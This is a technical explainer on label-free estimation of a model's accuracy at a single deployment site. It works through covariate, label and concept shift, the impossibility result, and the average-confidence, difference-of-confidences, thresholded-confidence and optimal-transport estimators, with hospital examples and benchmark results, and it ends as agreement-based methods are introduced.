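# Estimating a model's accuracy at a single deployment site without labels

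## What is being estimated, and why unlabelled data cannot settle it alone

Machine-learning models are often used in places where their developers didn't test them. A classifier trained on data from one group of hospitals may be used at another hospital, or a program that recognises animals may be used with a camera in a different forest, and its accuracy there can fall well below the figure its developers reported. Measuring the new accuracy directly requires labels, which are correct answers that someone has supplied for data from the new place, and these are slow and expensive to get. Some researchers therefore try to predict the accuracy from the new place's unlabelled data and the developers' existing labelled data.

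A hospital may have 2,000 scans without diagnoses and need to decide whether to use a model validated elsewhere. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same situation for a model trained on patients from Beijing and Shanghai and considered for use in Guangzhou. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) notes that performance in development may not carry over to the intended hospital. The hospital therefore needs to know what share of its own scans the model will get right. A ranking of candidate models doesn't provide that figure. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a label-free score that ranked six chest X-ray models much as their true performance did after a move between hospitals (rank correlation up to 0.943), but the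 best of the six may still be too poor to use. The same paper calls estimating performance on unlabelled data an open problem in itself.

### The quantities involved

The *source* is the labelled data that developers used to train and validate the model. The *target* is the unlabelled data on which the model will run. A *site* is one deployment domain, such as a hospital, a camera or a region. A *pooled shifted set* is a test set that mixes data from several sites, none of them in the source. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs whose predicted class matches the true label. A *label-free estimate* is a prediction of target accuracy made from labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

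Most label-free estimates start from the model's own probabilities. A neural-network classifier produces one raw score per class, $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad \text{with } T = 1 \text{ in the plain version.}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that largest value is its *confidence*.

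*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and the share of its predictions that are correct. In an example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. If a model were calibrated on the target, its average confidence there would equal its accuracy, and the hospital could use that average as its estimate. Modern networks tend to be miscalibrated even on data from the same source as their training data. On a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was well above its accuracy, while a much older five-layer design was close to calibrated.

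Guo and colleagues recommend *temperature scaling*, which divides every score by the same number, the $T$ in the formula. This preserves the order of the scores, so the predictions and accuracy don't change. A larger $T$ gives "more diffuse probability estimates" (*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, 2022). Developers choose the $T$ that maximises the likelihood of the true classes in a labelled held-out set. That set comes from the source, and Guo and colleagues assume that the test data follow the same distribution, so the procedure does not ensure that the confidence is right at a new hospital.

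The *signed error* of an estimate is estimated accuracy minus true accuracy, so it is positive when the estimate is too high. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the error across target sets, in percentage points of accuracy. MAE therefore depends on what counts as one target set. Treating forty-eight cameras as separate target sets can give a very different MAE from pooling them into one, even for the same estimator.

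### Sites in the WILDS benchmark

Many tests of these estimators use *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts of the kind that arise in practice. Each example is tagged with the domain it came from. Three of the datasets matter here, and they differ in what counts as a new site.

FMoW consists of satellite images that a model must sort into 62 kinds of building or land use. A site is one of five world regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania), all of which also appear in the training data. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards, at other coordinates, so only the period and the exact places are new. A standard model reaches 53.0% accuracy on the whole test set and 32.3% in Africa, with each of the other four regions between 55% and 60%. Accuracy on held-out images from the training years would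 not have revealed this weakness, because Africa was at 69.1%, well above Asia, Europe and the Americas.

In iWildCam, the inputs are photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, each camera is a site, and there are 182 classes, including "empty". Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing, with no overlap. Each camera contributes between 1 and 8,494 images, with a median of 194, so a few busy cameras can dominate a pooled figure. The same standard model scores 62.7% on the validation cameras and 71.6% on the test cameras, a gap that Koh and colleagues attribute partly to the share of empty frames.

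Camelyon17 contains small patches cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the model must predict whether each patch contains tumour. Each site is one of five Dutch hospitals. Three supply the training data, the fourth the validation set, and the fifth the test set, so test accuracy is not an average over hospitals. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. Accuracy is 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The accuracy at the fifth hospital has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed. The benchmark also balances each split to half tumour and half normal, which removes the differences in tumour frequency that hospitals would have in real use.

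### One set of scans, two accuracies

Suppose the hospital's model uses a single feature $x$, which is 1 if a scan shows a dense patch and 0 otherwise, and predicts disease exactly when $x = 1$. In the source, half the scans show a patch. Of the patients with a patch, 90% have the disease, and of those without one, 20% do. The model is right for 90% of patients with a patch and 80% of those without, so its source accuracy is 85%.

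Among the 2,000 scans at the new hospital, 1,400 show the patch, or 70%. There are no diagnoses. What is the accuracy there?

One possible assumption is *covariate shift*: the inputs that occur have changed, while the probability of each label given the input has stayed the same. A patch still means disease 90% of the time and its absence still means health 80% of the time, so the accuracy is

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.87.$$

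Another is *label shift*: the classes have become more or less common, while the inputs within each class have stayed the same. This is what one might expect at a referral centre, where the disease looks as it does anywhere and more people have it. The calculation takes one more step. In the source 55% of patients are ill. Of the ill, 9 in 11 show the patch, and of the healthy, 1 in 9 do. If a share $q$ of the new hospital's patients are ill, the patch must turn up in

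$$\tfrac{9}{11}\,q + \tfrac{1}{9}\,(1-q) = 0.7$$

of its scans, which gives $q \approx 0.833$. The model is right about the ill who show a patch and the healthy who do not, so its accuracy is $\tfrac{9}{11}\,q + \tfrac{8}{9}\,(1-q) = 0.83$.

| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with the patch | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients with the disease | 55% | 69% | 83.3% |
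| Model correct when the patch is present | 90% | 90% | 97.3% |
| Model correct when the patch is absent | 80% | 80% | 49.5% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The hospital can observe only the first row, which is the same for both targets. Under one assumption the model will do better than it did at home, and under the other it will do worse. The two predicted accuracies differ by 80 patients in 2,000. Two million scans would make the 70% more precise but would not show whether accuracy is 87% or 83%. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) makes the general point that when different shifts produce the same input distribution, even unlimited labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs cannot distinguish them. An algorithm can be designed to select one of the candidates, but its selection adds no information about which shift occurred.

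The table also shows why calibration on the source is weak reassurance about a new site. Suppose the model reports confidence 0.9 when it sees a patch and 0.8 when it does not, which makes it perfectly calibrated on the source. Its average confidence on the new scans is 87%, which equals its accuracy under covariate shift but is 4 points too high under label shift. In that case, its predictions with confidence 0.8 are right slightly less than half the time.

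Both assumptions are restrictive, and the target may satisfy neither. A patch may mean something different at the new hospital, for example because another illness common there produces similar patches, or because its doctors use a different threshold for diagnosis. Researchers call a change in the probability of the label given the input *concept shift*, a term that *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses alongside covariate shift. (Label shift usually changes this probability too, as the third and fourth rows of the table show, but only in a way determined by the new class frequencies.) If the model is right on a share $a$ of the scans with a patch and a share $b$ of those without, its accuracy is $0.7a + 0.3b$. If nothing constrains $a$ and $b$, that can be any number from 0 to 1.

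Some kinds of outside knowledge still leave the accuracy undetermined. A hospital that knew its disease rate to be 69% could rule out the label-shift explanation, but it could not conclude that the accuracy is 87%. With $a$ and $b$ otherwise free, that disease rate is compatible with any accuracy between 39% and 99%.

### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They assume complete knowledge of the joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source and of how often each input occurs in the target, which is far more than any hospital has. Under that assumption, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined if and only if the target's label-given-input probabilities can be. Anyone who could work out the accuracy of any classifier at the new site could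 therefore use the same information to work out the best possible classifier for it.

The label-given-input probabilities and the input frequencies together determine the accuracy of every classifier. If two different sets of label-given-input probabilities, A and B, both fit what is known, then some classifier's accuracy cannot be determined. We can build such a classifier by having it predict, for each input where A and B disagree, a class to which A gives less probability than B does. It makes more errors if A is true than if B is, and the available data are consistent with both.

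So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that is right whenever covariate shift holds must be wrong in some cases of label shift, and vice versa. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, one per class, mixed in different proportions in source and target. The impossibility result requires only one classifier for which the two assumptions give different answers, but they claim that the errors differ for every classifier. That is slightly too strong, and the last line of their derivation appears to be missing a minus sign. In the hospital example, a model that always predicts disease scores 69% under covariate shift and 83% under label shift, while a model that never predicts it scores 31% and 17%. Label shift therefore gives the higher score for the first model and the lower score for the second. With bell curves, the cut-off can be moved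 gradually from one of these extremes to the other, so some classifier in between must score the same under both assumptions.

A more important qualification is that the theorem concerns an "arbitrary classifier", while a hospital has one particular model. Estimating that model's accuracy requires much less information, because one needs only the average, $0.7a + 0.3b$ in the example, and not $a$ and $b$ separately. The classifier in the proof is built to exploit the disagreement between A and B, and nobody would train it on purpose. So the theorem leaves room for methods that succeed because ordinary trained networks fail in regular ways, for instance by losing confidence roughly in step with accuracy. But that regularity is also an assumption, and target inputs alone cannot confirm it.

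*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a related result for models that output a set of possible labels, with a guarantee that the set contains the true label at a chosen rate within every class. The paper shows that when inputs and labels may shift together without restriction, no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without target labels.

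### Which assumption fits a real site

The estimation problem becomes tractable once one makes an assumption about how the source and target differ. Under covariate shift, one can weight each source example by the ratio of its input's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. In the hospital example, scans with a patch get weight 1.4 and the others 0.6, which gives a reweighted source accuracy of 87%. Under label shift, the weights depend on the class instead, about 1.51 for the ill and 0.37 for the healthy, which gives 83%. Estimating the target's class frequencies from unlabelled inputs, the step that produced $q$ above, is a separate research problem, which *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) covers at length. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) explicitly assumes covariate shift.

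Covariate shift has a second condition: every input found in the target must also be possible in the source. This is trivial for a feature with two values but doubtful for images such as those in Camelyon17. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that traces most of the variation between hospitals in such data to differences in how laboratories stain their slides. A patch stained in a colour that the training hospitals never produced has no source example to reweight. These staining differences also count against label shift, since tumour patches at the new hospital do not look like tumour patches at the old ones.

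The wildlife cameras seem to break both assumptions at once. Koh and colleagues describe lighting, angle, background and vegetation that vary drastically from camera to camera, as do the relative frequencies of the animals. In tabular data, such as patient records, the most likely problem is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Yu and colleagues report experiments in which concept shift was prevalent in tabular data, while changes in the inputs dominated in image and text data. They think missing variables are often the reason for concept shift. For hospital records, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* cites results from about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of the care team came close to published models with access to the full record. If so much of the predictive signal comes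 from what staff do, the same entry seems likely to mean something different at a hospital with other habits.

Label-free estimation may still work, but whether it does is an empirical question that depends on the kinds of shift that occur at real sites and on how trained networks behave under them. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes existing methods as relying primarily on empirical heuristics drawn from model outputs, because rigorous theory is difficult. The evidence for these methods is their small average error on benchmark sets. Many of these sets pool data from dozens of places, so an estimate that is too high for one camera may offset one that is too low for another. It is therefore unclear whether an estimator that is accurate on average over pooled sets is also accurate at a single site, such as the hospital with 2,000 scans.

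## Estimates from one model's confidence

The hospital with 2,000 unlabelled scans has one piece of evidence about each prediction, which is the confidence the model attaches to it. *Average confidence* (AC) is the simplest estimate one can make from this evidence. It is the mean confidence over the $n$ target inputs:

$$\mathrm{AC}_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k \, p_k(x_i).$$

AC uses no source data, and it equals the accuracy if the model is calibrated on the target. For binary classifiers, *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that a procedure that could perfectly calibrate any model on any unlabelled set could also be used to find the model's exact accuracy there, and vice versa. Deriving calibration from accuracy requires the exact accuracy on every subset, such as the scans with confidence close to 0.8,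 which is more than a hospital needs for one overall figure.

The signed error of AC is $\mathrm{AC}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_T$, which is the model's overconfidence on the target. Garg and colleagues trained a 121-layer network, DenseNet121, on the FMoW satellite images and found that AC's estimates differed from the network's accuracy on the target sets by 33.5 points on average. Temperature scaling on source data reduced this error to 12.8 points, but the result varied widely between four training runs (a standard deviation of 12.1 points), so the correction probably failed badly in at least one. With a second network, ResNet50, temperature scaling reduced the average error from 34.6 to 5.0 points.

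### Difference of confidences

Developers have labels for the source, so they can measure the model's overconfidence there and subtract it from the average confidence on the target. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, define the *difference of confidences* (DoC) as the drop in average confidence from source to target, and the simplest estimate lowers the source accuracy by the same amount:

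$$\mathrm{DoC} = \mathrm{AC}_S - \mathrm{AC}_T, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T = \mathrm{Acc}_S - \mathrm{DoC}.$$

Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 94% average confidence on the source, and its average confidence at a new site is 84%. Its DoC is 10 points, so the estimate is 80%. One reaches the same figure by noting that the model is 4 points overconfident on the source and taking those 4 points off the 84%. The signed error is therefore

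$$(\mathrm{AC}_T - \mathrm{Acc}_T) - (\mathrm{AC}_S - \mathrm{Acc}_S),$$

or overconfidence on the target minus overconfidence on the source. If the true accuracy at the site is 72%, overconfidence has grown from 4 points to 12, and the estimate is 8 points too high.

Anyone implementing DoC from a later paper should check the sign. Garg and colleagues give the estimated *error* as source error plus target confidence minus source confidence, which in this example is 10 + 84 − 94, or zero. With source accuracy in place of source error, the formula is correct and gives the estimated target accuracy. Guillory and colleagues also describe "adding" the estimated accuracy gap to the source accuracy, but their definitions require subtracting it.

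The direct estimate is called DoC-Feat. The main version of the method doesn't assume that accuracy falls one point for each point of confidence lost, and instead learns the rate from labelled shifted sets. Developers can make these sets easily by blurring or otherwise corrupting source images whose labels they know. Suppose one corrupted set has a DoC of 5 points and an accuracy 8 points below the source, and another has a DoC of 15 points and an accuracy 24 points below. A line through these two cases predicts a loss of 1.6 points of accuracy for each point of confidence lost. At the site with a DoC of 10 points, the fitted estimate is 90 − 16 = 74%, six points lower than the direct estimate.

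Guillory and colleagues tested both versions on twelve networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fitted a separate line for each network and grouped related kinds of shift, so that the sets used for fitting had little in common with those used for testing. One group of synthetic shifts contained noise, weather effects and digital distortions, and another contained mostly blur. The natural group consisted of three newly collected versions of the ImageNet test set, a set of video frames, a set of artistic renditions and a set of sketches. ImageNet-A formed its own group because its real photographs were chosen so that an ImageNet classifier would misclassify them. The table gives the MAE in points.

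| Estimate | Blur and other synthetic shifts | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, unchanged | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| AC | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| DoC, direct | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| DoC, fitted on noise, weather and digital shifts | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| DoC, fitted on natural shifts | 9.6 | not tested | 29.2 |

All of these estimates are much better than assuming that accuracy stays the same. On the natural sets, though, the direct version of DoC improves on AC by only 1.5 points, which suggests that most of the overconfidence was absent on the source data and so could not be measured there. On ImageNet-A, the subtraction removed almost none of the error. Guillory and colleagues report that the confidence-based estimates were too optimistic in nearly all cases of natural shift, so averaging over more such sets would not make the errors cancel.

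Fitting helps when the labelled shifts resemble the one at deployment, but it can increase the error when they don't. Guillory and colleagues' line, fitted on natural shifts, had an error of 9.6 points on the blur group, more than twice that of the direct version and worse than plain AC. The fitted version also gained much less for networks already trained on synthetic corruptions, and for one of these it did worse than AC. Judging such methods on synthetic data alone can be misleading. A predictor based on the Fréchet distance, which compares the network's internal features on source and target, matched DoC on the blur group with an error of 3.8 points but had an error of 11.3 points on the natural sets.

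Some of the target sets contain only 200 or 30 of the 1,000 classes. For these, Guillory and colleagues computed source accuracy on only those classes and restricted the confidences in the same way. This gives the estimates an advantage they wouldn't have at a real site. The owner of a forest camera, for example, usually doesn't know in advance which of the 182 classes in iWildCam it will photograph.

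### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed to count confidences instead of averaging them. Their *average thresholded confidence* (ATC) starts from a score $s(x)$ that should be high when the model is likely to be right. On labelled source validation data, one finds the threshold $t$ for which the share of inputs scoring below $t$ equals the share that the model gets wrong:

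$$\Pr_S\big[s(x) < t\big] = 1 - \mathrm{Acc}_S.$$

One then keeps $t$ fixed and takes the share of target inputs scoring at or above it as the estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_T = \Pr_T\big[s(x) \ge t\big].$$

Suppose the model misclassifies two of ten validation images. The threshold is therefore set so that two of the ten confidence scores lie below it. If four of ten target images score below that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 60%.

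Suppose the ten validation images have confidences 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.68 and 0.55, so that two fall below a threshold of 0.75. Suppose the target images have confidences 0.97, 0.94, 0.90, 0.87, 0.83, 0.78, 0.71, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.44. AC then estimates accuracy at 76%, DoC at about 70%, and ATC at 60%. ATC predicts the largest loss here because an image whose confidence drops from 0.81 to 0.71 crosses the threshold, which lowers ATC's estimate by ten points but the average confidence by only one.

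The two validation images below the threshold need not be the two that the model got wrong. The model may have been wrong on the images with 0.93 and 0.55 and right on the one with 0.68. ATC then makes two mistakes about individual images, and these cancel in the total. The same bookkeeping gives its signed error on the target:

$$\Pr_T[\text{wrong and } s \ge t] \; - \; \Pr_T[\text{right and } s < t].$$

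Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets its confidence threshold so that, on the source data, the number of wrong answers above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it. Its accuracy estimate is accurate at a new site if these two numbers are still equal there, even if both have changed.

Garg and colleagues tried two scores, maximum confidence and negative entropy. Negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability. Predictions with probabilities (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same maximum confidence, but their negative entropies are −0.67 and −0.95, so the second is more likely to fall below the threshold.

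When ATC uses maximum confidence as its score, its estimate depends only on how the inputs are ranked. If a network inflated all its confidences without changing their order, the threshold would rise with them and the ATC estimate would stay the same, while AC would rise. With more than two classes, temperature scaling can affect ATC because it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. With two classes, temperature scaling always preserves the order, and negative entropy ranks the inputs exactly as maximum confidence does. For a binary tumour classifier, therefore, neither temperature scaling nor the choice between these two scores affects ATC.

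ATC needs confidence scores that take many different values. The two-valued hospital model of the previous section assigns confidence 0.9 to half the source scans and 0.8 to the other half, and it is wrong on 15% of them. A threshold can leave none, half or all of the scans below it, so no threshold matches the 15% error rate.

### How the estimates compared in the ATC experiments

Garg and colleagues compared the methods on corrupted and newly collected versions of ImageNet and of two collections of smaller photographs, on handwritten digits, on four WILDS datasets, and on four BREEDS datasets. They used DenseNet121 and ResNet networks for most image data and DistilBERT, a compact language model, for text. In each run they kept the model fixed, estimated its accuracy on every target set, and used target labels only to measure the error. The next table gives some of their MAE figures, in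 points, before and after temperature scaling on the source. The image results are for DenseNet121, and all results are averages over four training runs.

| Target sets | AC | DoC, direct | ATC, maximum confidence | ATC, negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1 → 6.0 | 8.1 → 5.8 | 3.9 → 2.2 | 2.1 → 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 7.9 | 3.3 → 2.5 | 2.6 → 4.9 |
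| FMoW | 33.5 → 12.8 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 3.1 → 2.7 | 3.0 → 2.7 |
| RxRx1 (cell images) | 7.9 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 6.0 | 4.7 → 4.6 | 4.4 → 4.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 8.0 → 2.4 | 2.4 → 2.3 | 1.7 → 1.6 | 1.6 → 1.6 |
| CivilComments | 16.8 → 11.0 | 13.3 → 11.0 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Living-17, unseen subpopulations | 35.7 → 26.1 | 31.7 → 25.7 | 16.2 → 14.5 | 13.0 → 11.4 |
| Entity-13, unseen subpopulations | 38.3 → 21.6 | 32.4 → 21.2 | 13.6 → 10.3 | 12.3 → 6.6 |
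| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 41.7 → 29.9 | 35.1 → 29.3 | 21.7 → 20.1 | 19.1 → 18.3 |

ATC has the smallest error in every row, often by a factor of two or more. It also depends much less than AC on temperature scaling, as expected, because it uses mainly the order of the scores. Garg and colleagues write that temperature scaling brought substantial improvements for all methods, but in their own figures, scaling nearly doubled the error of ATC's negative-entropy version on corrupted ImageNet images, and the same happened with ResNet50.

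ATC's advantage over AC is small on RxRx1, where the model must recognise which genetic treatment cells received and the shift comes from differences between experimental batches. It disappears with ResNet50. After temperature scaling, AC and the maximum-confidence version of ATC both miss by 5.2 points, and the negative-entropy version misses by 5.6. These results come from only three target sets, one of which has no shift, but batch effects in microscopy are similar to the staining differences between pathology laboratories.

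ATC's error also varies a great deal with the kind of shift. It is about 2.7 points on FMoW and 7.1 on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not, with target sets defined by the demographic group a comment mentions. The FMoW figure is an average over twelve target sets, which cover the five world regions separately and together in each of two periods. Because ten of the twelve are single regions, this is better evidence about individual sites than most benchmark figures, although a small average could still include a large error in one region.

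The worst results come from BREEDS, which groups ImageNet's classes into broader classes for the model to predict and treats the original classes as subpopulations. A model might learn "bear" from some species and then be tested only on others. On Living-17, one of the four BREEDS datasets, the estimate from ATC with negative entropy was off by 4.2 points when the target contained the same subpopulations as the source, and by 11.4 when it contained unseen ones. Across the four datasets, ATC's error on unseen subpopulations after temperature scaling ranged from 6.6 to 20.1 points, depending on the dataset and the score. A new hospital can present the same difficulty if its patients have forms of a disease that were rare at the source hospitals, even though the label is the same.

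#### Fitting DoC on BREEDS

The comparison above uses the direct version of DoC, but Guillory and colleagues recommend the fitted version, which needs labelled shifted sets. Garg and colleagues therefore tested that version too. They fitted a line on corrupted and newly collected images of the subpopulations in the source, then applied it to the unseen subpopulations. On Living-17, this reduced DoC's error from 24.41 to 13.26 points. ATC's error was 10.22 points without any labelled shifted data.

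A fuller table in their appendix gives slightly different figures for Living-17 and adds the other three datasets.

| Unseen subpopulations | DoC, direct | DoC, fitted | ATC, maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 24.3 | 13.7 | 10.1 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| Entity-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 |
| Entity-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 |

On Nonliving-26 the fitted DoC is slightly better than ATC, and on Entity-13 the two are nearly equal. Some of the ATC figures are lower than in the main results for the same datasets, so they are best compared only with the other figures in this table. Fitting removes a large part of DoC's error, so good labelled examples of shift are worth using when a team has them. The fitted line still misses by 8.6 to 18.1 points, because accuracy relates differently to confidence in subpopulations that were absent from the model's training data, and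 corrupted data from familiar subpopulations can't reveal that difference.

### A model in which ATC is provably right

Garg and colleagues also describe an artificial problem in which ATC gives the correct accuracy under one kind of shift. The problem has two equally common classes, −1 and 1, and two features. The sign of the predictive feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ always matches the class, and its size is spread evenly between a small margin $\gamma$ and a maximum $c$. The spurious feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ is either −1 or 1 and agrees with the class in a share $p_{\text{sp}}$ of the examples. For example, the predictive feature could be a measurement that always separates ill from healthy patients, and the spurious one a mark on the film that the source hospital uses mostly for ill patients. At a new site, the mark may agree with the diagnosis more or less often, but nothing else changes.

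A classifier with access to both features will often rely partly on the mark. Take $\gamma = 1$, $c = 9$, and a classifier that computes

$$z = x_{\text{inv}} + 3\,x_{\text{sp}},$$

predicts the class by the sign of $z$, and has confidence $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$. If the mark agrees with the class, the two terms have the same sign, $|z|$ is at least 4, and the classifier is right. If the mark disagrees, the classifier is wrong whenever the predictive feature is smaller than 3 in size. Since that feature ranges evenly from 1 to 9, this happens for a quarter of the patients with a misleading mark.

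Suppose 20% of source patients have a misleading mark. The source accuracy is then 95%, so ATC needs a threshold with 5% of patients below it. That threshold is $|z| = 1$, or a confidence of about 0.73. The patients below it are those with a misleading mark and a predictive feature between 2 and 4, again a quarter of the group. The classifier is right about those between 3 and 4, but ATC counts them as errors. This exactly offsets the errors between 1 and 2 that it leaves out because their confidence is above the threshold.

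Now suppose that 60% of the patients at a new site have a misleading mark. Accuracy falls to 85%. The share of patients below the threshold rises from 5% to 15%, so ATC also gives 85%. ATC still matches the accuracy because the shift changes only the size of the group with misleading marks, not its composition. Average confidence falls from 96.7% on the source to 90.5% at this site, so AC overestimates accuracy by 5.5 points and DoC by 3.8. In simulations by Garg and colleagues, ATC also followed the accuracy as they varied the spurious correlation, but AC and DoC did not.

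They prove that ATC's error vanishes in this setting as the source validation set grows, for any linear classifier that gives positive weight to the predictive feature. The guarantee for a finite validation set is loose. If the classifier also gives positive weight to the mark, then with $n$ labelled source examples and a share $1 - p_{\text{sp}}$ of misleading marks, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8/\delta)}{n\,(1-p_{\text{sp}})}}$$

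with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 2,000 source examples, a fifth of them with misleading marks, and 95% certainty, the bound is about 11 points.

#### A small change that makes ATC too optimistic

The proof requires the predictive feature to have the same range in source and target. Garg and colleagues show that ATC can overestimate the accuracy if the feature's maximum is lower in the target. In the example, suppose the predictive feature ranges from 1 to 3.5 at the new site instead of from 1 to 9, as it might at a clinic that sees patients early, when the ill and the healthy differ less. Among patients with a misleading mark, the classifier is now wrong about the 80% whose predictive feature is below 3, but only the 60% whose predictive feature is above 2 fall under ATC's threshold. This happens because the low-confidence correct answers between 3.5 and 4 have disappeared, while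 all the high-confidence mistakes between 1 and 2 remain. If 20% of patients have a misleading mark, as in the source, the true accuracy is 84% and ATC gives 88%. If 60% do, the true accuracy is 52% and ATC gives 64%.

In this example, a milder narrowing leaves the estimate exact as long as the maximum stays at 4 or more, because confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers become more common at the same rate. If a site changes gradually, ATC might therefore stay accurate for a while and then become increasingly optimistic, and no one could tell from the estimate alone when this began.

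### What a site has to be like

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) states that AC and ATC require covariate shift. The narrowed site shows that covariate shift is not sufficient for ATC to be accurate. The sign of the predictive feature determines the class both in the source and at the site, so the probability of each label given the input is unchanged, and every input that occurs at the site could also occur in the source. ATC's estimate is still wrong by 4 or 12 points.

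AC has a similar problem. Suppose half the source scans with confidence 0.8 are easy and half are hard, and the model gets 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones right. Its average accuracy on these scans is 80%, so it is calibrated at this level on the source. At a site that receives only the hard scans, accuracy at confidence 0.8 will be 65%, although the chance of a correct answer on each scan hasn't changed. For AC to be safe under covariate shift, the confidence would have to match the chance of being right on every input, but calibration guarantees this only on average over inputs with the same confidence.

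DoC can tolerate a constant amount of overconfidence, so it suits a site where the model's average confidence falls as much as its accuracy. A hospital with noisier scanners might be such a site. DoC does not suit a site where the model confidently classifies unfamiliar cases, because its average confidence then hardly changes. The BREEDS results show that ATC's estimates also get worse in such cases, though by less. Under concept shift, accuracy can fall while the scans and the model's confidences stay the same, in which case the AC, DoC and ATC estimates do not change.

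The fitted version of DoC also requires labelled sets that resemble the site. In experiments on film and business reviews, Moreo could meet this requirement for changes in class frequency by drawing source samples with different proportions of positive and negative reviews and fitting the line on those. He could not imitate a change from one kind of review to another without labelled examples from the target, so he fitted the line on 100 random samples of source data. Such samples differ from one another only by chance, so the fitted line contains no information about the new kind of review.

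### Newer estimators

Researchers still treat AC, DoC and ATC as methods that a new estimator should beat, though this does not show that they are the most accurate for a given site. Moreo chose DoC and ATC as two of his three reference methods because of their strong results in recent years. The third was LEAP, which is built for label shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) used AC, DoC and ATC as baselines for a new method designed for covariate shift. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares the same three, along with versions that treat each class separately, with a newer estimator called MOVAL.

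Some newer methods improve on plain confidence by adding an assumption. *Confidence optimal transport* (COT), another of the baselines in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, assumes that the classes are about as common in the target as in the source. It assigns a class to each target input so that the totals match the source frequencies, then measures how far the model's probabilities are from the assigned classes. AC can be seen as the same calculation with each input assigned to the class that the model predicts. That assignment always gives the smallest distance, which explains why AC tends to underestimate the error.

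The hospital from the previous section shows what the added assumption can cost. The model gives 70% of the new scans a probability of 0.9 for disease and the remaining 30% a probability of 0.2. Let the distance for a scan be one minus the probability of its assigned class. AC then implies an error of 13%, or an accuracy of 87%. In the source, 55% of patients were ill, so COT can assign disease to only 55% of the new scans and must label 15% healthy against the model's strong prediction. The estimated error rises to

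$$0.55 \times 0.1 + 0.15 \times 0.9 + 0.30 \times 0.2 = 0.25.$$

COT's estimate is therefore 75%, while the true accuracy is 87% under covariate shift and 83% under label shift. The estimate is too low in both cases because the disease has become more common, which violates COT's assumption that the share of ill patients stays the same. If that share had stayed at 55%, the same adjustment away from the model's predictions would have helped correct for overconfidence.

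## Estimates from agreement between models

AC, DoC and ATC each use the confidences of one model, and all three can greatly overestimate its accuracy when it is confidently wrong. The hospital can also run several models on its 2,000 scans and compare their predictions. The *agreement* of two models is the share of inputs for which they predict the same class, so calculating it requires no labels.

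The simplest method uses the rate at which two models agree as an estimate of their average accuracy. If they agree on 70% of the scans, the estimate is 70%. This is roughly right on source data for two training runs of the same network, if the runs together are well calibrated, but in general agreement and accuracy differ. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more useful connection to accuracy in how agreement changes from source to target.

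### Two lines with nearly the same slope

Baek and colleagues start from *accuracy-on-the-line*, a finding that Miller and colleagues published in 2021. If we plot each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, the points lie close to a straight line for many shifts. We could use this line to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels, which the hospital doesn't have.

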